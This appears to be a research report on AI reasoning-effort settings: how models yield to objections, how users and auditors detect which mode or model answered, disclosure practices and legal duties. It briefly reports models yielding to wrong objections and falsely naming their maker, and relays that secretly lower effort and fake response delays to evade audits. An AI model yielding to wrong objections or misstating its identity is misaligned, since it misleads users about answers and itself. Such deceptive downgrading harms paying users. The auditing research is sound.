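Effort levels should also be compared by the gap between how often a model yields to right objections and how often it yields to wrong ones. Suppose that higher effort cuts an assistant's yielding to wrong objections from 30% to 10%. If its acceptance of right objections falls only from 80% to 78%, the gap grows from 50 points to 68 and its judgment has improved. If acceptance falls to 60%, the gap is still 50 points and the assistant has merely become firmer. A test therefore needs to give one model both right and wrong objections at different effort levels.

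The studies cover different parts of what is needed:

| Study | Did one model's reasoning vary? | Did the test include right corrections? |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, through the prompt | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, for two of eight models | No |
| *HireWatch* | Yes, through thinking effort | No, the pressure came from a memo |
| Grok 4.1 | Yes, thinking on or off | No |
| Lee | Yes, through the length of the reply | Yes, but without evidence |
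| Tang and colleagues | No | No |
| Islam and colleagues | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues | No, training varied | Yes, with evidence |
| Shapira and colleagues | No, models and prompts varied | Yes, from users and trusted sources |

Chang also used correct hints, though not to test the effect of reasoning effort. He added a second model that, without being given the correct answer, checks whether an answer follows from the reasoning before it. In his tests, this reduced yielding to wrong hints to zero and still let through 88% of the valid ones.

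Tests also need to vary the evidence. Ma and colleagues supplied evidence only when it was correct, so a model that accepted every reference note would score very well on their measure of updating. A fuller test would pair both right and wrong objections with no evidence, good evidence and misleading evidence. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it should also separate easy-to-check claims from hard-to-check ones, since an average over both depends mainly on the mix of questions.

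Effort levels are also hard to compare because effort changes the first answer. At high effort, a model starts with more right answers, and its remaining errors are probably the hardest to correct, so its correction rate could fall even if it had become no more stubborn. Experimenters can avoid this problem by putting the same first answer into the conversation at every effort level and varying only the reasoning that follows the objection. Lee kept the first answers nearly identical, but used small models with no explicit effort setting. Running this design on a commercial assistant at low, medium and high effort, several times per question, would show whether the effort level changes the assistant's judgment or only its willingness to give way.

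## Whether a user can tell which mode answered

A researcher can fix the effort level and repeat a question many times, but a user normally sees one answer and has to guess how the assistant produced it. The wait, any reasoning on the screen, the writing style and what the assistant says about itself are all unreliable clues, and a single wrong answer gives very little evidence of which mode answered. Specialists can often identify a model, and sometimes check an effort level, but they need many purpose-built questions.

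### Delay

Reasoning takes time, so a longer wait suggests more reasoning, and for some models this is a good clue. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, gave models puzzles at a low and a higher effort level and recorded the median response times. Only the two GPT models got the same type of puzzle, so most of the rows cannot be compared with each other.

| Model | Low effort | Higher effort |
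|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.7 seconds | 24.9 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.9 seconds | 32.2 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.4 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.8 seconds | 28.5 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Someone using Gemini 4 Argon could tell the two levels apart by timing the response with an ordinary clock. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference in response time was 0.8 seconds, which a slow connection could easily hide, although its score on the puzzles rose from 76% to 99%.

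People also rate delayed replies as more thoughtful even when the same model wrote them. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, and the first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Trust in the information did not differ significantly between the groups.

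Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some others suspected a technical problem. Almost a fifth of the people who waited 20 seconds for every reply said they had noticed no delay.

The effect may be weaker when people compare two answers directly. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyzed blind votes between AI answers to questions that the voters had chosen themselves. Voters did not detectably favor answers that congestion had slowed down. But the same words did worse when the operator replayed a stored copy than when they unfolded on the screen as usual. Tan's participants got used to one speed and rated the whole session, which may explain why waiting time affected them more.

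A relay, a company that passes requests on to a model's maker, could also fake the delay. Zhang and colleagues built one that secretly lowered the effort of Gemini 3 Flash. Its replies took 7.6 seconds, compared with 34.1 seconds from an honest relay. After the researchers added an artificial wait, the replies took 31.6 seconds, so a user timing them would have found nothing wrong.

### Visible reasoning

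A summary of the model's reasoning is good evidence that the model reasoned, but a missing summary is weaker evidence that it didn't, because ChatGPT has not always displayed reasoning when it was brief.

The content of the summary can also give some idea of the effort level. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) used an AI judge to score summaries from 1 to 5 on four features, including caution and checking the details of references. At low effort, 95.9% of the summaries scored 1 or 2 for checking details. Scores were more spread out at high effort, and only high-effort summaries got a 5. A reader who had seen many summaries from both levels could probably guess the level fairly well.

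Most users see too few answers labeled by mode to learn to tell the modes apart, and guessing the mode would not let them judge whether to believe a particular answer. High effort produced more references that the researchers could verify, but among answers at the same effort level, those with more careful-looking summaries did not consistently have better references.

Visible reasoning can still make people more trusting. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants commonly took a chatbot's thinking time as a sign of effort. When the chatbot gave practical, expert-style advice, the thinking displays led them to report more trust and acceptance. A user who sees a summary may therefore trust an answer more without learning anything about its accuracy.

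### Style and length

Blind comparisons suggest that high-effort answers often do not look clearly better, which makes it hard for users to judge the mode by quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* collects votes from people who compare two models' answers during ordinary conversations. After an adjustment for style, GPT-5 ranked lower at higher effort levels, placing 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first without extended thinking and fourth with it, though the two versions tied for first when votes were not adjusted for style.

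These are 2025 models, and the voters were choosing the answer they preferred, not guessing how the model had produced it. Still, someone who assumed the better answer came from more reasoning would have been wrong about GPT-5 more often than right.

A study of fiction found a similar result. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared short stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in 84 of 140 votes when GPT-5 set its own reasoning length, and in 88 of 140 when it used high effort, which made its reasoning about one and a half times as long. The four-vote difference is well within chance. The readers also agreed with each other only slightly more than if they had voted at random.

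An AI judge scored the same stories and favored the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, 20 of which were by two DeepSeek models. The human readers gave the reasoning models only 55.2% of their votes. So the stories differed in ways that software detected consistently but that had little effect on which story people preferred.

Style is more useful for recognizing a model than for recognizing its effort level. In August 2025, when many users were complaining that GPT-4o had been replaced, an anonymous developer built a website where people could compare GPT-4o blind with the fast version of GPT-5. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. These people may not be typical, so this is weak evidence about preferences.

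According to First AI Movers' *GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* (2025), the site's developer told both models to write short answers without formatting because "otherwise it's too easy to see which one is which". A regular user may well notice a change of model from the headings and bullet points. But formatting is little help in telling the effort level in ChatGPT, because one model now serves every level.

A change of model can also go unnoticed. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a user described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The user wrote that the work was so good that they knew about the switch only because they were explicitly notified.

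### Asking the assistant

A language model has no built-in way to look up its own name. It can repeat what its system prompt says or produce a likely answer based on its training. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used the developer interface, where no company prompt named the model, to ask GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were. Both readily answered that they were Claude 2.0.

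The question was leading, and both models are old. But the researchers also found that one line in the system prompt could give a model a true or false identity. In word-association tests, GPT-4o then linked "I" and "me" with whichever name it had been given. An assistant's statement about its identity is therefore only as reliable as the company's system prompt.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classified the ways models misidentify themselves, such as giving another model's name or naming the wrong company as their creator. *STEMMA* (2026) found that some models, under adversarial questioning, claimed to come from another developer, most often Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ordinary users rarely question an assistant that way, so these errors may be less common in normal use.

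A model sometimes identifies itself correctly when the service's label is wrong. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports a service that offered Llama 4 Maverick but ran Gemma 4. The model called itself Gemma 4, and the billed token count also matched Gemma 4.

Models can also report little about how a company is running them. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) tested whether a model could name its own numeric precision, which is how finely the computer stores the numbers that make up the model. An ordinary model was right 11.5% of the time, no better than guessing. After special training, one model was right 99.9% of the time, so a model can learn to do this, but a developer has to train it deliberately.

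None of these tests required a model to name its own effort level. Claude might be able to repeat the effort value, since the software writes it into the prompt. But a correct value would not tell the user how much the model had reasoned about the previous message, because under adaptive thinking the amount varies from turn to turn. More generally, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe their own behavior in generic terms, and that more capable models were no better at describing theirs.

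### What one bad answer reveals

A wrong answer feels like evidence of a careless mode, but most of the time it changes the odds very little. Suppose that an assistant sends 93% of messages to a fast mode that is wrong 20% of the time, and 7% to a reasoning mode that is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 messages, the fast mode handles 930 and gets 186 wrong, while the reasoning mode handles 70 and gets 7 wrong. The probability that a wrong answer came from the fast mode is

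P(fast | error) = 186 / (186 + 7) ≈ 96%

It was 93% before the user saw the error. A right answer is even less informative, lowering the probability from 93% to 92%.

The user learns little from the error because the fast mode was already very likely and makes mistakes only twice as often as the reasoning mode. If messages split evenly between the modes, the same error would raise the probability of the fast mode from 50% to 67%, a bigger change that still leaves a one-in-three chance that the reasoning mode answered.

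The 7% is the share of ChatGPT's free users who used a reasoning model each day, according to an August 2025 statement by Sam Altman quoted in Willison (2025). The share of messages answered by a reasoning model may have been quite different.

A long pause is a stronger clue than an error, but it can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 90% of answers from the reasoning mode take more than ten seconds, and that busy servers make 5% of answers from the fast mode take as long. Out of the same 1,000 messages, the reasoning mode gives 63 slow answers and the fast mode about 47. When a user waits more than ten seconds, the chance that the assistant reasoned is only about 58%.

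### How many trials a fair test needs

A user who suspects that an assistant has got worse could run the same kind of task many times under two conditions, such as two effort levels, and compare the success rates. The number of trials needed in each condition is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

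The tester needs about 2,900 trials per condition to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, but about 80 trials per condition to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. A programmer who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day could detect the larger fall with four days of work in each condition. Detecting the smaller fall would take about seven months in each, and both the assistant and the programmer's work would change during that time. The 3% drop that Anthropic measured in Claude Code in April 2026 was therefore too small for any individual to confirm.

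A large loss is also hard to detect if it affects only some tasks. Suppose that success falls from 80% to 60% on a quarter of a user's tasks and stays the same on the rest. The overall rate then falls only to 75%, and the user needs about 1,100 trials per condition instead of 80 to detect the change. Testing only the affected kind of task would bring the number back to 80, but the user would have to know which kind that is.

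The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that only the chosen condition changes. If an automatic router picks the mode, the user can't set the condition. A grader who knows which answers came from the suspect version may judge them more harshly, so someone else should hide the labels first.

### What specialists can detect

Most auditing methods check which model a service is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison of two distributions. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether chance could explain the difference between the two sets of answers. This requires reference answers from the genuine model but no access to the service's internals.

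Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could defeat such tests. The provider could run the genuine model at lower numeric precision, which changes the answers only slightly, or substitute a cheaper model for a random share of requests. It could also try to recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

These tests have found problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial resellers and found that what one of them sold as GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official model's in mathematics and science. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) found downgraded models and irregular prices among ten such commercial services. Passing Model Equality Testing does not prove that a service is honest,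 because the test covers only the answers the tester collected.

Newer methods are much cheaper to run because they use very short questions with no right answer, on which models have strong and stable preferences. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked models to pick a color of the rainbow. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose red 20 times out of 20, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. With ten well-chosen questions, the researchers could tell with 99% accuracy which of 25 models was answering. They designed the method from the viewpoint of a website that wants to know which model is behind a visiting AI agent, perhaps to attack it.

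Parikh identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". Forty answers were enough to pick the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, though adding a system prompt lowered the accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Of 96 services running open models, 92 matched the model they claimed to run. One of the other four matched its model with reasoning turned off. This shows that a change of mode can be detected from one-word answers, even when the service runs the model it claims to.

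Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, needed 250 requests for each audit, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. Their method also flags some services that run the right model with different settings, and it can't distinguish these from services that run a different model. It could therefore show a user that something had changed, but not whether it was the model or the effort.

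Other methods check the number of hidden reasoning tokens on the bill. *CoIn* (2025) has an outside auditor verify the count and whether the hidden text is meaningful, and it caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. The provider has to cooperate by committing to a record of the hidden tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the count from the prompt and the answer. Both methods can reveal that a provider has charged for too many tokens, but an accurate bill may still be for a lower effort level than the customer requested.

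Zhang and colleagues describe their method as the first for auditing effort itself. It compares a service's answers with each other, so it needs no trusted copy of the service. The tester sends the same puzzle twice, once at the effort level the customer pays for and once at a lower one, in random order. The higher level should give the better answer more often if the service respects the setting, whereas both levels are equally likely to do so if the service ignores it.

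The tester ignores ties. If the higher level wins s of the d pairs that have a winner, the evidence score is

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s (1 − f)^(d − s) df

The score is the amount of money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and dividing it among several betting strategies. Each strategy bets a different fraction f of its money on the higher level every time. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the service passes when the score reaches 20. Six wins in a row give a score of about 18, and seven give about 32. The tester can stop as soon as the service passes, which avoids unnecessary testing.

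The method worked on 20 of 27 models. On a test relay that Zhang and colleagues controlled, every service that used the requested effort passed, as did 3.7% of those that secretly lowered it. They then ran 89 audits on seven commercial relays. One relay passed all of its audits, and the other six failed 20 in total. In 9 of the failures the relay appeared to provide less reasoning than requested, and in 11 it appeared to provide more, which can also make money for a relay that charges by the token.

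Some of these labels are doubtful. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one relay scored 90% at the higher level and 72% at the lower, and another scored 90% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues labeled the first an upgrade and the second a downgrade, although the results are almost identical and close to the 95% and 67% they had measured on a connection that applied the requested level. The clearest cases are much more convincing. With Gemini 4 Argon, one relay scored 1% at the higher level and 2% at the lower, whereas the model scores 100% and 10% when the service applies the requested level.

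The method also failed on some of the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra solved even the hardest version of every type of puzzle at low effort, and Claude Fable 5.2 adapted its reasoning so well that an audit would have cost more than $10. If low effort does as well as high on puzzles like these, a user loses little from a hidden downgrade, but other tasks may be different. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave equally good answers at both effort levels in 29 of 30 pairs, but on the easy questions used by Kelly and colleagues, higher effort nearly doubled its chance of being right on all sixteen tries.

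Zhang and colleagues also reported that the gap between effort levels changed from date to date, even on an honest connection. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% at low effort on October 24 and 87% on November 11. But they used only 38 and 36 pairs on those dates. By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 98 trials on each date, so chance may explain much of the change.

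| Method | What it checks | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Whether the answers match the claimed model's | Reference answers from the genuine model |
| Parikh, Yan and colleagues | Which known model is answering | Stored answer profiles for the candidate models |
| Miao and colleagues | Whether the service behaves like the official one | A trusted official service |
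| *CoIn* | Whether the count of hidden tokens is honest | The provider's cooperation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a higher effort setting has any effect | Control of the setting, and puzzles that separate the levels |

These methods are mostly for software that calls a model directly. A chat subscriber could use the last method by asking a difficult question several times at each of two effort levels, in new conversations. This would show whether the menu setting makes a difference, but not which mode an automatic system chose for an earlier message. Suspicions about the model's own maker are harder to test because its official service can't serve as the trusted reference. The tester would need answers saved before the suspected change.

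### The Fable 5 shutdown

Even if users can't recognize a weaker model from its answers, its effects might show up in the work they finish. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, made it possible to check this, because everyone lost the model at the same time, whatever they were working on.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Most Fable users also moved to Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable's 80.0%.

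The main measure was the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. Hua compared how each group's results changed over the same dates, to separate the effect of losing Fable from anything that affected all developers at once. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the data are compatible with no effect.

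Five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 gave a similar result. Among 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The share of pull requests that failed automated checks hardly changed either. One of the upgrades was to Opus 4.7, which came out just as Claude Code's instruction to write less took effect. Hua suggests the instruction may have lowered the merge rate that week.

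The merge rate is an insensitive measure, however. Before Fable's release, its future users already got about 93% of their pull requests merged, which left at most seven points for improvement. Given the width of the interval, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about four points or more. To produce an effect that large, Fable would have had to get more than half of the otherwise unmerged pull requests merged.

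A merge is also weak evidence of quality, since it mostly shows that the developer considered the work done. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged their own work in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request waited less than half an hour.

Other features of the data would also make a real difference look smaller. When Fable came back, only about 27% of its former users' pull requests named it, so the "Fable" period included much work by other models. Hua estimated the effect for a pull request that actually used Fable at 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Some of the work credited to Fable may also have come from Opus, because Fable's safety classifiers handed certain requests to it. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name a model in a way Hua could use, though these were merged about as often as the others.

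The study compared two models, not two effort levels. The developers also knew which model they had lost, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed a secret switch. Hua attributes the small effect to developers mostly giving AI tools tasks that the older model can already do. That fits the experiments in which extra reasoning made little difference on easy work. If Hua is right, many people could use a weaker mode for weeks without finishing any less.

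The developers might still have worked harder to achieve that result. Hua's data do not include the time they spent correcting code before opening a pull request. Former Fable users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, which is some evidence against a large loss of time. But Hua had no reliable control group for that measure, and developers could have kept up the pace by working longer hours or choosing easier tasks.

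## What products disclose about effort

Users can rarely tell from an answer how much reasoning went into it, so they depend on what the company tells them. In late 2026, ChatGPT and Claude show the selected effort level before an answer, but no chat product appears to label each finished answer with the level used. Developers learn more, mainly because they get a count of reasoning tokens.

### What each product shows

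According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the Claude app displays the model and effort level next to the send button. Users see a timer while Claude reasons and a summary they can open afterwards. Claude Code shows the effort level in the session header but hides the reasoning unless the user turns summaries on, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

In the table, a dash marks a point that remains unclear. It does not mean that the company discloses nothing.

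| | ChatGPT | Claude app | Claude Code | Gemini app | Developer interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode shown before the answer | Model and level, but Instant can add reasoning on Business | Model and level | Model and level | Model, and "Extended thinking" if selected | The developer sets it or accepts a published default |
| Mode shown after the answer | Model name, since August 2025 | Model name after a safety switch | Session's level, on request | — | Model name |
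| Count of reasoning tokens | No | No, only a timer | Billed, even when hidden | No | Yes |
| Visible reasoning | Yes, but sometimes missing after an automatic switch | Summary | Hidden by default, summary optional | — | Summary at most |
| Notice of fallbacks | Some rules published, notice of each switch unclear | Yes, for safety switches | Yes | Rule published, notice unclear | Claude reports a refusal and its category |
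| Log of default changes | Yes, with gaps | — | Yes, by version | — | Defaults listed by model |
| Notice of experiments | In general terms | — | After a developer noticed one | — | — |
| Fixed version | Named models, until OpenAI retires them | Named models | Yes, by full model name | Chosen model, until a usage limit | Claude: yes, by full model name |

The first row covers settings, but the model may not be following the setting shown on the screen. When a Claude Code user changes the effort level mid-task, the header shows the new level while Claude may still be working at the old one. Employers can also cap effort. The menu hides levels above the cap, but a programmer who types one by name gets the highest allowed level instead. In an interactive session, the warning about this goes to a debug log that few people would think to open.

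Claude Code handles one case well by showing users, before they send a message, whether typing "ultrathink" can raise the effort of that turn. If it can, the word appears in rainbow colors. If the word stays plain, the effort level will not rise, although Claude still gets an instruction to reason more deeply.

### Automatic switches that leave no trace

When ChatGPT switched to reasoning automatically, it might not show a reasoning trace if the reasoning was brief. Users who selected Thinking themselves always got one, according to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. The trace was therefore less dependable for users who hadn't chosen to have the model reason, even though they needed it more.

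Automatic switches from Instant to Thinking did not count toward the allowance for manual Thinking, so users could not detect them by checking how much of it was left. On the Plus plan, Instant could take in 32,000 tokens of conversation. Thinking could take in 256,000, including its output, but only if the user had selected it. If someone pasted in a 60,000-token contract, the same reasoning model could apparently use the whole contract after a manual selection but only part of it after an automatic switch.

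In OpenAI's defense, ChatGPT only failed to show brief reasoning, which probably changed most answers very little. OpenAI says Instant now switches automatically only for safety for Plus and Pro users, so they no longer have this problem. Business users can still have reasoning added under Instant. The October 2026 guide to ChatGPT's models dropped the note about missing traces, so it is unclear whether Business users will always see one.

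### The same label for different amounts

Anthropic calibrates its effort scale separately for each model, so the value behind "medium" differs between models. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium did at least as well as Opus 5 at high on coding and office work. A user who upgrades and sees the label change from high to medium may therefore see no drop in quality.

After a fallback, the effort level can stay the same while the amount of reasoning changes. If a security question on Opus 5.5 sets off a classifier in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 takes over and keeps the level of the flagged request. A session at Opus 5.5's default of medium stays at medium, although Opus 4.8 normally runs at high. Claude Code announces the change of model, but because the level is still called "medium", a user could easily assume that the amount of reasoning is the same.

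Model names have the same weakness. In Claude Code, the short name "opus" selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the Chat tab runs its own tuned version of GPT-6.2 Sol, so a test of GPT-6.2 elsewhere may not describe the version in Chat. Under the GPT-6 label, OpenAI uses GPT-6 Sol for the settings from Instant to Extra High and GPT-6 Astra for Pro, so moving the slider one step from Extra High to Pro changes the model as well as the reasoning.

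There is a good argument for letting the meaning of effort labels change over time. Most people want "medium" to mean a sensible balance, and the amount of reasoning this takes changes as models improve. A label tied to a fixed number of tokens would soon stop giving them that balance. But a user who wants to compare this month's answers with last month's needs to know when the meaning changed, and can't learn that from the label.

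### Defaults that depend on the plan

Two people who have never changed a setting may have different defaults. Before version 2.1.280 of Claude Code, which introduced Opus 5.5, the default model was Sonnet 5 for Team Standard seats and Opus 5 for Team Premium seats. The default effort level can also depend on the product. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5.5 defaults to medium effort in Claude Code but to high effort when a developer calls it directly.

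A saved effort level may not carry over to a new model. Claude Code used to store one level for all models, but it ignores that older user setting on Opus 5.5, so a programmer who had saved "high" starts at medium after upgrading. Anthropic documents this, and its test results give a reason for it, but the programmer would have to read a long settings page to learn about the change.

The official logs can leave gaps. In March 2026, an entry reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* announced medium effort on Opus 4.6 for Max and Team subscribers. The April entry that reversed the change, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, moved Team, Enterprise and developer accounts "from medium to high". Enterprise and developer accounts must therefore have been on medium too, though the March entry didn't name them. The April entry left out Pro and Max, but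 Anthropic wrote on April 23 that all users now defaulted to high or above. Other entries may fill these gaps, but a Max subscriber who read only these two could not have worked out when their default went back up.

A similar case occurred in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, when GPT-6.1 Terra arrived there in October. OpenAI noted that "some Plus and Pro users" might see Terra at Medium in the default presets where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol at Light, but did not explain in the note who these users were or why their presets differed. Enterprise and Edu workspaces kept their presets, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*.

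### The companies' reasons

Simplicity is the reason OpenAI gives most often. In a note copied in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), it said the March 2026 menu would make it easier to choose the right level of reasoning. TheWinCentral noted that under 1% of paying subscribers had reportedly used the Light level, which OpenAI dropped in June. People do struggle with the choice. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described a "jumble" of model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers that users had to sort out for themselves.

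This strongly supports asking users to decide less, but only weakly supports telling them less, since a person can ignore a detail hidden behind a small icon. The companies could better argue that some people would misread the detail. A user might distrust a correct answer labeled "low effort" for no good reason, or stop checking answers labeled "max".

Delay and cost are also real problems, and both contributed to Claude Code's lower default in the spring. By July, business customers were worried about large AI bills, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Anthropic promoted the effort control as a way to balance cost against capability. These are reasons to vary the amount of reasoning, but they don't explain why a company would withhold the amount afterwards, since displaying a number takes no noticeable time or money. Displaying it may raise costs indirectly,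 because users who see a low level may ask for a higher one.

Companies have a better reason for secrecy when they are running experiments. If people know that they are in the low-effort group, they may rate the answers lower for that reason alone. The waiting-time study described earlier supports this worry, since a delay alone made replies seem more thoughtful. Medical researchers have the same problem, and they usually tell participants that they are in a trial but not which treatment they are getting. A chat company could do the same and reveal the groups when the test ends. Until then, some users would blame the test for every bad answer.

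Companies also want to protect the reasoning itself. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, its reasons for hiding the full text included competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model's reasoning. Competitors could use that text to train their own models. The Claude app cuts off a displayed thought process when safety systems flag it as risky, and tells the user that the rest is unavailable. These concerns are about the content of the reasoning, and an effort level and a token count reveal very little of it. All three companies already give developers the token count.

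### Maier's argument about quality control

Andreas Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the critics' case most clearly. In *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), he argues that a company can set the quality of a hosted model through "a control the seller holds and the buyer cannot read". A company could turn the control down to save money, without any malfunction or intent to harm, and its customers would see only that the answers had become somewhat worse.

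Maier's example is Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 5.5, which compares the model with Opus 5 on nine tests. On one, Terminal-Bench-Science, the score rose from 29.0% to 58.7%. He points out that the page mentions testing at maximum effort but doesn't specify the effort level for the Opus 5 column. If Opus 5 ran at a lower level, part of the improvement would come from the difference in effort.

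An effect this large is possible, since Claude Fable 5's score on hard programming tasks nearly tripled between its lowest and highest effort levels. But "maximum effort" more naturally refers to both columns. Maier's other listed gains are also much smaller in proportion, such as 63.6% to 67.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. That doesn't rule out a lower setting for Opus 5, because some tests depend on effort much more than others. The criticism of the launch page is fair whatever the explanation, because one more sentence there would have answered the question.

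Maier notes that Opus 5.5 costs developers 20% less per token than Opus 5, which counts against the theory that Anthropic was holding back the old model to sell the new one at a premium. He argues that the company's cost of running the model falls by 40% because the model deliberates less, while subscribers pay the same monthly fee.

This last step doesn't follow. A model can become cheaper to run because it needs less computing for each token, and Opus 5.5 also produces output more than 30% faster. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level. But its default is one level lower, and the public figures don't show whether a typical subscriber is getting more or less reasoning than before.

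The best reply to the broader argument is that some buyers can partly check what the effort setting does. A developer can run the same fifty tasks every month at the same level and compare the token counts. If the average fell from 8,000 to 5,000 with no change of model, the developer would have good evidence of a cut in effort, though not of worse answers. Chat subscribers can see only the label, and the company decides what it means. For them, Maier's argument is largely right about what a company could do, but it is not evidence that any company has done it on purpose.

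### Legal duties

No law or regulator's guidance in the EU or the US appears to specifically require a company to tell users that it has changed an assistant's reasoning effort, though some general rules come close to requiring this. No transparency index appears to score companies on whether they give this notice.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Makers of general-purpose models must also give technical documentation to companies that build on them. Neither duty covers how long a model reasons about a particular message.

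EU consumer law is more likely to require disclosure. Article 19 of the 2019 Digital Content Directive applies to services supplied over a period of time, which would include a chat subscription. A company may change the service beyond what is needed to keep to the contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, and the company charges nothing extra and informs the consumer clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give notice in advance, and the consumer can normally end the contract.

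A large and lasting cut in reasoning could arguably fall under this article. However, consumers lose the right to leave if they can keep the unmodified service at no extra cost, and a company could argue that anyone can move the slider back up. That would be a good defense of a lower default but a poor one of a shorter "Extended" setting like the one ChatGPT had in January 2026, because users had no way to restore the setting's earlier length. The directive protects only consumers, so it would not help a company whose programmers use Claude Code.

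In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertised a certain amount of reasoning and secretly provided less might violate it. But if a company sells a "Medium" effort setting without defining it, deception is hard to prove because the company has promised very little.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, came closest among transparency indexes to covering changes in effort. It gave developers credit for publishing a change log and a system for numbering versions. Both criteria were about models, so a company could have met them and still changed its default effort without telling anyone.

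### What would help users find the cause

Each of the proposed remedies would answer a different question about a puzzling answer:

| Remedy | Question it would answer | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A mode receipt on every answer | Did these two answers come from different modes? | Whether the mode caused the difference |
| A dated log of default changes | Did the product change when my results did? | Whether the change affected this answer |
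| Notice of experiments | Could someone with my settings be getting different treatment? | Which group I am in, until the test ends |
| A fixed model and level | Does the difference persist when neither can change? | The role of chance and of the system prompt |
| Regular figures for reasoning tokens at each level | Does "medium" still mean what it meant last month? | How long the model reasoned about my question |

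A mode receipt would be a short record attached to each answer, listing the model, the effort level, the number of reasoning tokens, and whether a router, usage limit or safety filter had changed anything. Companies already have this information, and developers get much of it. For example, Anthropic says that when a safety classifier on Claude Fable 5.1 declines a developer's request, the response includes the refusal category.

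In the earlier example of the office manager with the lease, the assistant gave a right answer and then a wrong one, and there was a 42% chance that effort had dropped in between. With a receipt, the manager would know whether it had. But even if the receipt confirmed a drop, the assistant might have given the wrong answer anyway. Out of 100 such questions, it gets 30 wrong at low effort and 10 wrong at high effort. If high effort would fix 20 of those 30 errors and add no new ones, the chance that the drop caused the manager's error is 20 in 30, or about 67%.

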